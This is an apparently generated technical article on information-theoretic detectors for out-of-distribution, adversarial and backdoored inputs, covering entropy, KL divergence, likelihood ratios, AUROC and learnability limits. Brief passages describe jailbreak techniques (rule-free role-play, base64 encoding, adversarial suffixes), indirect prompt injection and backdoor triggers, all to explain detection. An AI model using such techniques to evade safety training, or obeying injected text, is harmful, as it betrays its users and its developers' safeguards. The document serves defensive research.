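# Information-theoretic measures for detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

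## The measures and the inputs they are meant to separate

Developers train a machine-learning model on a sample of data, and the accuracy they measure holds for new inputs from the same source. In use, the model also receives inputs from other sources. Some arrive by accident, such as a scan from a hospital whose machines differ from the ones that supplied the training images. People design others to make the model fail. A detector is a procedure for distinguishing such inputs from ordinary ones. It computes a number for each input, called the detector score, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Many of these scores come from information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to measure uncertainty and the length of messages.

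Statisticians have studied outliers for decades, but research on detecting them in neural networks is more recent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to about 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple score, the probability that a classifier gives to its top label. A low value counts as a warning. Dozens of more elaborate scores have followed, but the paper reports that the simple one still tends to perform competitively with them.

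### Inputs from another source

For a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs, an in-distribution (ID) input is drawn from the same distribution as those photographs, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different one. An OOD input can differ in two ways. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was not in the training data, such as an airplane, so none of the classifier's possible answers is right. In covariate shift, the class is familiar and only the appearance has changed, as in a cartoon of a cat. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift formally as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels given the input stays the same.

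Papers disagree on whether a detector should flag the cartoon cat. *COOkeD* (2025) counts it as ordinary, on the grounds that a good classifier should label it correctly, and aims to detect only new classes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) aims to detect both new classes and old classes with a new appearance. Its ordinary data are ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and its unusual data include handwritten digits, which are new classes, and corrupted ImageNet photographs, which are old classes that look different. Flagging a corrupted photograph would therefore count as correct in the second paper's evaluation but as a false alarm in the first's, so results from the two kinds of paper are hard to compare.

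The meanings of "near" and "far" also vary. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) defines them by how close the unseen class is to a known one, so for the cat–dog classifier a wolf is near OOD and an airplane is far OOD. In *COOkeD*, near-OOD data differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD data also differ in appearance. In both usages, near-OOD inputs look like the training data and far-OOD inputs do not, and near-OOD inputs are harder to detect.

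### Inputs that an attacker built

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard vocabulary for attacks. The latest final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor centred on attacks against AI agents, and it is taking comments until 18 December.

The 2025 glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. For example, an attacker alters a stop sign slightly, and a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit sign. The survey by Karunanayake and colleagues gives the usual mathematical form, in which the attacker takes an input x and a classifier f and looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with the size of δ no greater than a limit ε. "Size" may mean the largest change to any one pixel or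 the ordinary distance between the two images. A common search method, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point within the limit and repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the model's error, returning the result to within the limit whenever a step goes outside it. Because the result can look identical to the original, the same survey classifies adversarial examples as covariate shift and places them closer to the training data than any other kind of shifted input.

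A jailbreak prompt gets a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Some users tell the model to play a character who has no rules. Others write the request in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Automated search can also produce an adversarial suffix, a string appended to the request that makes the reply likely to open with a word such as "Sure". Vassilev and colleagues explain the encoding trick as a mismatch in which the prompt lies outside the distribution of the model's safety training but inside that of its general training, so the model can decode the request but fails to refuse it. "Out of distribution" therefore has meaning only relative to a specified distribution. A role-play prompt in fluent English may be ordinary as text and still be unlike anything in the safety data.

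Prompt injection exploits the way applications join untrusted text to instructions from a more trusted party. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to forward the user's email instead. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the text in something the model reads. In the direct form, the user types the overriding instructions. Many writers use "prompt injection" only for the indirect form.

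A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a model produce an output the attacker chose. The attacker has to tamper with the model beforehand, for instance by adding altered examples to its training data. In the NIST example, a square of white pixels makes an image classifier return a target label. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase that works as a jailbreak on any request. According to the glossary, a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or users would notice it. A detector can use this rarity, although a rare phrase can consist entirely of common words.

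### Unusual, wrongly handled, malicious

These labels mix three properties, each of which can occur without the others. An input is unusual if it is unlike the training data, wrongly handled if the model's output for it is wrong, and malicious if whoever sent or altered it meant harm.

A pencil drawing of a cat that the classifier labels "cat" is unusual, but it is neither malicious nor misclassified. If the classifier labels a small fluffy dog "cat" in a photograph from the collection that supplied the training images, the output is wrong even though the input is ordinary and nobody meant harm. A classifier that is 95% accurate misclassifies one ordinary input in twenty. A user who asks a chatbot in plain words how to break into a neighbour's email account, and is refused, has sent a malicious prompt that is neither unusual nor mishandled.

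Real failures often combine two of the properties. Karunanayake and colleagues cite the first fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot, in May 2016, in which the vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They call the trailer a natural adversarial example, which is a loose use of the term, since no one had altered anything.

A low likelihood is evidence that an input is unusual, and an uncertain prediction is evidence that the model may be wrong, but inferring an attack from either requires a further assumption about how attackers behave. Even the link between uncertain predictions and unusual inputs is weak, and Li and colleagues base their argument on this. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels to assign, not whether the input came from another distribution. A cat–dog classifier may label an airplane a dog with full confidence if the airplane shares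 the features that separate dogs from cats, and it may be uncertain about an ordinary photograph of a cat or dog. Li and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores carry errors that no refinement will remove. They also grant that these scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, so the practical issue is how often unusual inputs make the model uncertain.

### Surprisal and the quantities built from it

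Suppose a classifier with the labels cat, dog and fox gives one photograph the probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and another the nearly equal probabilities q = (0.34, 0.33, 0.33).

The surprisal of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability:

s(i) = −log₂ p(i)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. Under p, "cat" has a surprisal of 0.515 bits, "dog" 2.322 and "fox" 3.322. A certain outcome has zero surprisal, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Surprisal is also the length of the codeword that an ideal compression scheme would give the outcome, so compressed file size can serve as a detector score. An input's likelihood under a model is the same information before taking the logarithm, so low likelihood means high surprisal.

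Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution:

H(p) = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

For p, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.157 bits. For q, it is 1.585 bits, which to three decimals is the maximum for three labels, log₂ 3. The entropy of a model's predicted distribution for a single input is called the predictive entropy. The formula does not use the true label, so a model that is confidently wrong has low predictive entropy.

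Cross-entropy is the average surprisal when outcomes follow one distribution and somebody reckons with another. If labels really occur with the frequencies q and the surprisals come from p, then

H(q, p) = −Σ q(i) log₂ p(i) = 0.34 × 0.515 + 0.33 × 2.322 + 0.33 × 3.322 = 2.04 bits.

Some of that is unavoidable, because even the right distribution leaves 1.58 bits. The excess is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

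KL(q||p) = H(q, p) − H(q) = 0.45 bits

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. With outcomes drawn from p and surprisals computed from q, the divergence is 0.41 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another, on average:

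I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

Let a hidden coin toss Z decide whether the label Y follows p or q. If Z is unknown, Y follows the average of the two, (0.52, 0.265, 0.215), which has an entropy of 1.475 bits. If Z is known, the entropy is 1.157 bits for p or 1.585 bits for q, which averages to 1.371. The difference, 0.104 bits, is the mutual information between Y and Z. If q is instead (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), which is as confident as p but favours fox, the mutual information rises to 0.365 bits. Mutual information is large when the alternative distributions are each confident but disagree.

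Perplexity applies to text. A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a probability in light of the ones before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

PPL = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

If a model assigns the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average surprisal is 2.05 bits and the perplexity is 4.1, roughly what it would be if the model had four equally likely choices at each step. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the perplexity is 3.0. The more even probabilities give the lower perplexity, although they gave the higher entropy, because perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the tokens that occurred, while entropy depends on those of all the tokens that could have occurred.

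### From a score to a detector

Suppose a detector scores ten inputs by predictive entropy. Six are ordinary, with scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2, and four are OOD, with scores 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.5. No threshold separates the two groups, so the detector will flag some ordinary inputs (false alarms), let some OOD inputs through (misses), or both.

| Flag scores above | False alarms | Misses |
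|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.80 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| 1.25 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off over all thresholds, and the area under it is the AUROC. This area equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ordinary one. The four OOD inputs and six ordinary inputs form 24 pairs. The OOD input at 0.4 scores higher than three ordinary inputs, the one at 0.9 scores higher than five, and the other two score higher than all six. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, though many papers multiply these values by 100.

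FPR@95 instead fixes the threshold so that the detector accepts at least 95% of ordinary inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. With only six ordinary inputs, 95% means all six, so the threshold must be 1.2 or above. Two of the four OOD inputs then pass, and FPR@95 is 50%. The name confuses newcomers because "positive" means ordinary in this literature, as Karunanayake and colleagues explain. A "false positive" is therefore an unusual input that the detector accepted, which a security engineer would call a miss.

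A detector can have a fairly good AUROC and a poor FPR@95. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares seventeen detectors in a hard setting where the ordinary inputs have shifted in appearance and the OOD inputs differ only in class. The best detector had an AUROC of 80.1 but still accepted 55.8% of the OOD inputs. A standard score based on the classifier's largest raw output had an AUROC of 61.3 and accepted 87.1%.

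### When attacks are rare

Neither number depends on how often unusual inputs arrive. Suppose a detector for attacks has an AUROC of 0.95 and its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for ordinary inputs and one for attacks. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary inputs then catches about 75% of attacks. The figures below show the results for a million inputs as attacks become rarer.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
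|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 375,000 | 25,000 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,500 | 49,500 | 13% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75 | 49,995 | 0.15% |

The detector is the same in every row. At one attack in ten thousand, a person who reviews its alarms would open more than 660 harmless inputs for each real attack. In general, if a fraction π of inputs are attacks and the detector catches a fraction t of them while flagging a fraction f of ordinary inputs, the share of alarms that are real is

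πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

and AUROC does not fix that share, because π is no part of it. Raising the threshold helps at a price. With the same bell curves and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector in the last row would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch 22 attacks out of 100. For half of its alarms to be real while it still caught 75 of the 100, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0075%, and an AUROC quoted to two decimals gives hardly any information about performance out there. Karunanayake and colleagues recommend the area under the precision–recall curve where the class of interest is rare, precision being the share of alarms that are real. That helps only if the test data contain attacks in a realistic proportion.

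### Which distribution to measure

Entropy, surprisal and the rest are properties of a probability distribution, and a learned system offers several. The airplane that a classifier confidently calls a dog has low entropy in its predicted label, and it may have a very high surprisal under a model of pet photographs. The choice of distribution therefore matters at least as much as the choice of formula. Researchers have built detectors on the following:

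- **The input.** A density model, trained to assign probabilities to whole images or texts, gives each new input a surprisal without any need for labels. A very high value is suspicious, and so is a very low one, since nearly all the probability lies in the typical set, the outcomes whose surprisal is close to the entropy.
- **The predicted label.** Its entropy is high when the classifier cannot decide among the classes it knows.
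- **The model's parameters.** Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. The mutual information between label and weights is high when those settings disagree about an input, and it accounts for one of the two parts into which predictive entropy splits.
- **The internal representation.** Between input and output a network computes long lists of numbers. One can fit a distribution to the lists that the training data produce and measure how improbable a new one is.
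- **The next token.** A language model supplies the surprisal of each token in a prompt, which tends to be high for a suffix of gibberish. It also supplies the entropy of its own predictions as it writes the reply, and there an unusually low value can be the warning.

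## What any test can separate in principle

Whichever distribution a detector measures, it has to decide which of two sources an input came from. If ordinary and unusual inputs overlap, some inputs could have come from either source, so no score can sort all of them correctly. Statisticians have worked out how well the best possible test can do, and that limit applies to every score in this field.

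In a small example that shows most of these results, ID inputs are numbers drawn from N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs are drawn from N(2,1), the same curve centered at 2. An input of 3 is probably OOD, an input of −1 is almost certainly ID, and an input of 1 is equally likely under both.

### The likelihood ratio

The best score for telling the two sources apart is the likelihood ratio,

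LR(x) = p(x|OOD) / p(x|ID),

where p(x|ID) and p(x|OOD) are the probability densities of the input under each source. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the one that flags the inputs with the highest ratios catches the most. A developer can think of the false-alarm rate as a budget. Flagging a small region around x costs p(x|ID) in false alarms and gains p(x|OOD) in catches, so the budget goes furthest on the regions with the most gain per unit of cost.

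Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the ratio is the best score whether a developer caps one kind of error or weighs the two against each other. Only the threshold changes. Because the ratio gives the highest catch rate at every false-alarm rate, it also gives the highest AUROC. The formula doesn't include labels or a classifier's errors, which is why Paplhám and colleagues treat OOD detection as a different problem from estimating how far a classifier falls short of the best possible one.

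In the example, the ratio is e^(2x − 2). It rises with x, so the best detector flags values of x above a threshold, and its AUROC is 0.92. A threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms and catches 64% of the OOD inputs. If the two sources are equally common, a threshold of 1 gives the fewest errors. If only one input in a hundred is OOD, this threshold rises to 3.30, and the detector catches fewer than 10% of the OOD inputs.

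The logarithm of the ratio is the surprisal of the input under the ID distribution minus its surprisal under the OOD distribution. Its average over OOD inputs is KL(OOD||ID), so the KL divergence is the average evidence from one OOD input. For these two bell curves it is 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, in either direction. Nats are the units when the logarithm is natural.

### How much error must remain

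The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no inputs in common. When the two sources are equally common, every detector has an error rate of at least

½ − ½ TV(ID, OOD),

and the likelihood ratio test reaches that floor. In the example, the event with the largest gap is "x is above 1", which has probability 84.1% under the OOD curve and 15.9% under the ID curve. The distance is therefore 0.68 and the lowest possible error rate is 15.9%.

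Total variation (TV) also limits the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). At any threshold, the catch rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most TV, so the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. Here that limit is 0.95, and the best score reaches 0.92.

Pinsker's inequality connects this distance to the KL divergence, measured in nats:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Pinsker's inequality is most informative for distributions that lie close together. If the OOD inputs came from N(0.2,1) instead, the divergence would be 0.02 nats, so TV could not exceed 0.1, and no detector of single inputs could have an error rate below 45% or an AUROC above 0.60. For the original pair, whose divergence is 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives only TV ≤ 1, which is true of any two distributions. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), gives a bound of 0.93 for that pair. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), it is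 tighter than Pinsker's whenever the divergence exceeds 1.594 nats.

### Why a perfect model of the ordinary data is not enough

A developer usually has plenty of ID data but may have no OOD data, which leaves the numerator of the ratio unknown. A common substitute is to flag inputs with low ID density. In the example, that means flagging numbers far from zero in either direction. The AUROC drops from 0.92 to 0.86, and at a 5% false alarm rate the detector catches 52% of the OOD inputs instead of 64%.

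The inputs 2 and −2 have the same ID density, but the likelihood ratio is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2, so p(x|ID) alone does not determine the ratio. A better density model would not help, because the density in this example is already exact.

Low density is the best score against some alternatives. If OOD inputs were as likely to come from N(−2,1) as from N(2,1), the likelihood ratio would grow with distance from zero on both sides, and density would rank inputs correctly. More generally, flagging low density is equivalent to a likelihood ratio test against an alternative spread evenly over all possible inputs, so a developer who uses density alone is still assuming an alternative.

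Whether data are spread evenly depends on the format used to record them. The density of the stored values gives an AUROC of 0.92 if a file stores each number x as e^x, but only 0.5, equivalent to guessing, if it stores e^(−x). The likelihood ratio is the same in every format because changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

Li and colleagues use the same pair of bell curves to show that the best-fitting model need not be the best detector. They model the ID data as N(μ,1) and vary μ. Setting μ = 0 reproduces the true distribution, but detection improves as μ moves to the left. The AUROC is highest in the limit as μ goes to minus infinity, where the model's divergence from the truth is infinite. A model centred far to the left gives larger numbers lower densities, which is the same ranking the likelihood ratio produces. The AUROC is 0.92 at μ = −1 but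 0.5 at μ = 1, and ID data alone don't show which way to move μ. Li and colleagues report a similar conflict in density models of image features.

### One input or a batch

The picture changes when a detector can judge many inputs together. If n independent inputs all come from the same source, their log-likelihood ratios add up. Stein's lemma gives the rate at which errors then disappear: with the false-alarm rate held fixed, the lowest possible miss rate falls roughly as

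exp(−n · KL(ID||OOD)).

*Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2026) writes the divergence in the opposite order. The order doesn't matter for bell curves of equal width, but in general the order above is correct when the false alarm rate on ID data is fixed. The paper also gives an exact formula for the miss rate for these equal-width curves, and the middle column below shows its results for the running example.

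| Inputs in the batch | Lowest miss rate at 5% false alarms | exp(−2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 14% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 9 | 0.0007% | 0.0000015% |

The lemma describes the rate of decline for large n, so the true miss rates are well above exp(−2n) in small batches, though they still fall very fast. With the harder alternative N(0.2,1), a single input provides almost no evidence, but a batch of 271 is enough to bring both error rates down to 5%.

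Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) relied on this in an early experiment on adversarial examples, *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They ran a two-sample test, which takes a batch from each of two sources and checks whether the sources could be the same. Their version searches a family of functions for the one whose average differs most between the batches, then resamples the data 10,000 times to find how large a difference chance alone would produce. They used MNIST handwritten digits, Android apps, and serum samples from cancer patients and healthy people. They counted an attack as detected at a given batch size only if the test rejected all 200 random batches of that size, and about 95% of ordinary batches passed.

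Fifty adversarial examples were usually enough for the test to detect an attack. An attack on a linear classifier needed only 10. An attack that alters a few influential pixels of a digit needed 100, or 50 when the researchers tested each class of digit separately. The exception was an attack on decision trees that changed one pixel on average, which the test missed on MNIST even with 500 examples. The measured difference between batches was about 0.10 both for that attack and for untouched test images. The test also cannot tell an attack from a harmless change, since blurring the images raised the difference to 1.02, higher than any of the attacks did.

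The test also cannot identify which inputs in a batch were altered. Grosse and colleagues tried it on single inputs, along with some simple outlier rules, and found that many of these methods could not confidently handle such high-dimensional data.

A batch helps much less if an attacker mixes a few altered inputs into ordinary traffic. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each of N inputs is altered with probability γ, and attacked and clean batches are equally common, any test's error rate is at least ½ − ½ γN · TV. Here TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and altered inputs. With one altered input in a hundred on average and a batch of 50, the error rate is at least 25% even if altered inputs look nothing like clean ones, because most attacked batches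 contain no altered input.

### A score cannot add evidence

Few detectors work on the raw input. Most use something that a model has computed from it, and the data processing inequality limits what they can gain. For any computation f,

KL(f(ID)||f(OOD)) ≤ KL(ID||OOD).

Total variation obeys the same rule, so using a model's output instead of the input can never reduce the lowest possible error rate. If a detector in the running example receives only |x|, the size of the number without its sign, the divergence falls from 2 nats to 0.94 and the lowest possible error rate rises from 15.9% to 21.7%. By Stein's lemma, a detector that works on large batches would then need about twice as many inputs for the same miss rate. If a cat–dog classifier gives airplanes and dogs the same output probabilities, no function of those probabilities, including entropy, can separate them.

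A computation loses no information about which of two distributions an input came from if the likelihood ratio can be calculated from its output. Aksoy and colleagues trained a small network to separate two overlapping four-dimensional Gaussian distributions, and its error rates came close to the best possible. But the network had labelled examples from both distributions, which a classifier trained only on in-distribution data does not have.

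Li and colleagues tried to measure how much evidence real networks discard. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the internal features of image classifiers, using labelled ID and OOD examples that ordinary detectors don't have. On a difficult set of new classes, the oracle's AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect even with features from the largest network they tried, which was pre-trained on images from across the internet. They call this error irreducible, but that holds only for linear rules, since a curved boundary might remove some of it. The best standard detector did consistently worse than the oracle, so part of the problem is also that developers don't know which features to look at.

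*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes a proposition that, for any score that gives many different inputs the same value, there are other distributions whose scores are distributed exactly like the ID scores. Against those distributions, the detector's catch rate equals its false-alarm rate. For example, if the score is |x|, deleting the minus signs from ordinary inputs produces such a distribution. The scores don't change, but anyone who saw ten of the inputs would notice that all were positive, which happens in only one of 1,024 batches of ten ordinary inputs.

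### When the alternative is unknown

Some developers use a collection of other data in place of the unknown OOD distribution and train a classifier to distinguish it from ID data. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives an input probability c of being OOD, then c/(1 − c) estimates the likelihood ratio without modeling either density. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this for individual pixels of an image.

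The estimate is right only for the stand-in data. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of OOD images. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Grosse and colleagues trained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. It caught over 99% of one kind of altered digit and 84% of another when the attacks were ones it had trained on, but they acknowledge that later attacks based on optimisation got past it.

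In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from ID data alone. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches that of the best available rule as the training set grows, with one guaranteed rate that holds for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. No algorithm can do this if every pair is allowed, except in the trivial case where the available rules all flag the same inputs.

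The running example shows why overlap is a problem. Suppose the OOD inputs might come from N(2,1) or from N(−2,1). The best rule is to flag numbers above 1 in the first case and numbers below −1 in the second, and each rule has an error rate of 15.9% in its own case. The ID data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm must choose one rule without knowing which case applies. The lowest error rate it can achieve on average over the two cases is 21.7%, however many ID examples it has.

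Detection can remain unlearnable even when the distributions do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for cases where the set of available rules has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and includes rules that accept infinitely many inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination, and it is finite for ordinary neural networks. In standard learning theory, by contrast, a finite VC dimension is normally what makes learning possible.

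Fang and colleagues also identify cases where detection is learnable. With fully connected networks and no overlap between ID and OOD data, detection is learnable exactly when the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images form a finite set, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 256^3072 possible values, so this result helps little in practice. When only a finite number of ID distributions can occur, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single rule is close to the best possible on both the ID data and every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues consider this condition realistic for far OOD, where images differ clearly from the ID data in both content and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

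Part of this pessimism comes from demanding a single guaranteed rate. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish uniform from non-uniform learning. Uniform learning requires one sample size to be enough for every distribution in the family, while non-uniform learning lets the algorithm keep drawing ID examples for as long as the particular distribution requires. All of their results below assume that ID and OOD inputs do not overlap.

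| What the developer also knows | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Impossible | Impossible |
| The minimum gap between ID and OOD inputs | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| A limit on how abruptly the ID or the OOD density changes | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| The ID region is convex, with no holes or dents | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
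| The ID region is convex and the ID data have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work. To see the difficulty, suppose ID inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, except for one hidden point, and every OOD input sits at that point. No input could have come from both sources, so a detector that rejected only that point would never be wrong. But the ID examples contain no information about where the point is, and a rule that accepts most of the interval will usually accept the hidden point too.

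The simple method behind the second row accepts every input within distance τ of a training example and flags the rest. If the gap is at least τ, it never accepts an OOD input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all ID inputs. But the developer has to know τ beforehand, and the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A small colour image has 3,072 dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties like this gap. That is plausible, but they don't test it in their paper.

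### Detectors that do not know the attacker

An attacker can choose the alternative deliberately, and Pichler and colleagues analyse this case for backdoors. They compare detectors that must decide whether an attacker has replaced a fraction of a model's training examples, giving each detector more information than the last. The weakest receives the trained model and some clean examples. A stronger one receives the training data, a still stronger one also knows the clean distribution exactly, and the strongest knows the attacker's distribution as well. The strongest can therefore use the likelihood ratio test, whose error follows from total variation.

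Their impossibility theorem covers every detector that lacks the attacker's distribution, even one with access to the exact clean distribution. The detector must work for all pairs of clean and backdoored distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. With β = 0.001, the two distributions barely overlap. Yet if there are infinitely many possible inputs, the lowest error rate the detector can guarantee is still 50%. If there are finitely many, the number of training examples it needs grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs.

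The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose clean inputs are drawn uniformly from a huge set, and the attacker draws from a secret subset a thousandth its size. A defender who doesn't know the subset sees only distinct, random-looking inputs from either source. The first clue is a repeated input, which becomes likely only when the sample size approaches the square root of the subset's size.

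For an error rate of 10%, the theorem requires at least 10^942 training examples for MNIST images and 10^3697 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Of the datasets Pichler and colleagues list, only small tables of measurements need a feasible number of examples. The minimum is about 10 for Iris, a table of flower measurements, and about 100,000 for a table of heart disease records.

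These figures apply to detectors that must work for every clean distribution and every attack. The theorem rules out a detector with a guarantee that assumes nothing about the data or the attacker. It does not show that a backdoor in a particular image classifier is undetectable, because photographs are nothing like uniform noise, and Pichler and colleagues say explicitly that detection can work in specific scenarios. A corollary extends the impossibility result to judging whether a single input carries a trigger. Pichler and colleagues also prove that when the set of possible inputs is small enough, a detector given only the clean distribution can reach any chosen error rate above zero with enough training data.

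They also construct an attack on a specific family of detectors. The data are labelled points in a plane. The detector projects each labelled point onto a fixed direction to get one number, then tests whether these numbers fit the clean distribution. An attacker who knows the direction flips a point's label and moves the point so that the distribution of the numbers stays the same. In their demonstration with 150 training points, each altered with probability one half, the attack moved the classifier's decision boundary, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24, well above the usual threshold for rejection.

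## Entropy of a classifier's predicted label

The detector scores that take the least compute come from a classifier's own output, and they need no second model or retraining. By the data processing inequality, they contain no more information about an input's source than that output does.

### From logits to a score

A classifier with K labels ends by computing K numbers, f(1) to f(K), called logits. A logit can be any real number, and a larger one means stronger support for its label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

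p(i) = exp(f(i)) / Σ exp(f(j))

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, and a low value is suspicious. Predictive entropy, H(p), uses all of them, and a high value is suspicious. A third score is the KL divergence of p from the uniform distribution u, which gives every label the probability 1/K. It equals log K − H(p), so it ranks inputs exactly as entropy does, only in reverse. The energy score leaves out the division and uses the sum itself:

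E = −ln Σ exp(f(j))

Raising the logit of any label lowers the energy, so high energy suggests that an input may be adversarial or out-of-distribution. The table gives all four scores for a classifier with the labels cat, dog and fox.

| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Largest probability | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from uniform (bits) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 3, 2) | 0.991 | 0.083 | 1.502 | −8.01 |
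| (4, −1, −2) | 0.991 | 0.083 | 1.502 | −4.01 |
| (8, 8, 2) | 0.499 | 1.013 | 0.572 | −8.69 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.576 | 1.407 | 0.178 | −2.55 |

The first input is less suspicious than the last by every score. The first two inputs differ only in energy. Their probabilities are identical because subtracting 4 from every logit divides the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same amount. The third input has strong support for both cat and dog, as a photograph of the two animals together might, while the fourth has weak support for every label. The third input is the most suspicious by largest probability but the least suspicious by energy, and the fourth is the most suspicious by entropy. With only two labels, the largest probability and the entropy would always rank inputs in the same order, because one probability determines the other.

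The logarithm of the largest probability equals the largest logit plus the energy, which is 8 − 8.01 in the first row and 4 − 4.01 in the second. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, note that ordinary inputs tend to have a high top logit and a low energy, so the two partly cancel in the softmax score. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a top probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, and gave a picture of a house number a top probability of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

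Liu and colleagues also argue that the higher an input's energy, the lower its probability density. The connection is loose because adding a constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not the training loss, so the loss alone does not determine an ordinary input's energy.

### The 2016 baseline and two successors

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made the largest probability the standard baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel set two tasks, predicting which ordinary inputs the classifier will get wrong and recognising inputs from another source. Later work often separated them.

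On the first task, the AUROC was 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. On the second, a CIFAR-10 classifier separated its own test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. Results were worse when the two sources were similar. A network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text separated that text from blog text with an AUROC of only 0.61. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence from uniform and found that its results closely tracked those of the largest probability.

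Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading the top class probability as a literal degree of confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The baseline still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it depends only on how inputs rank by top probability, and most real digits scored higher than the noise.

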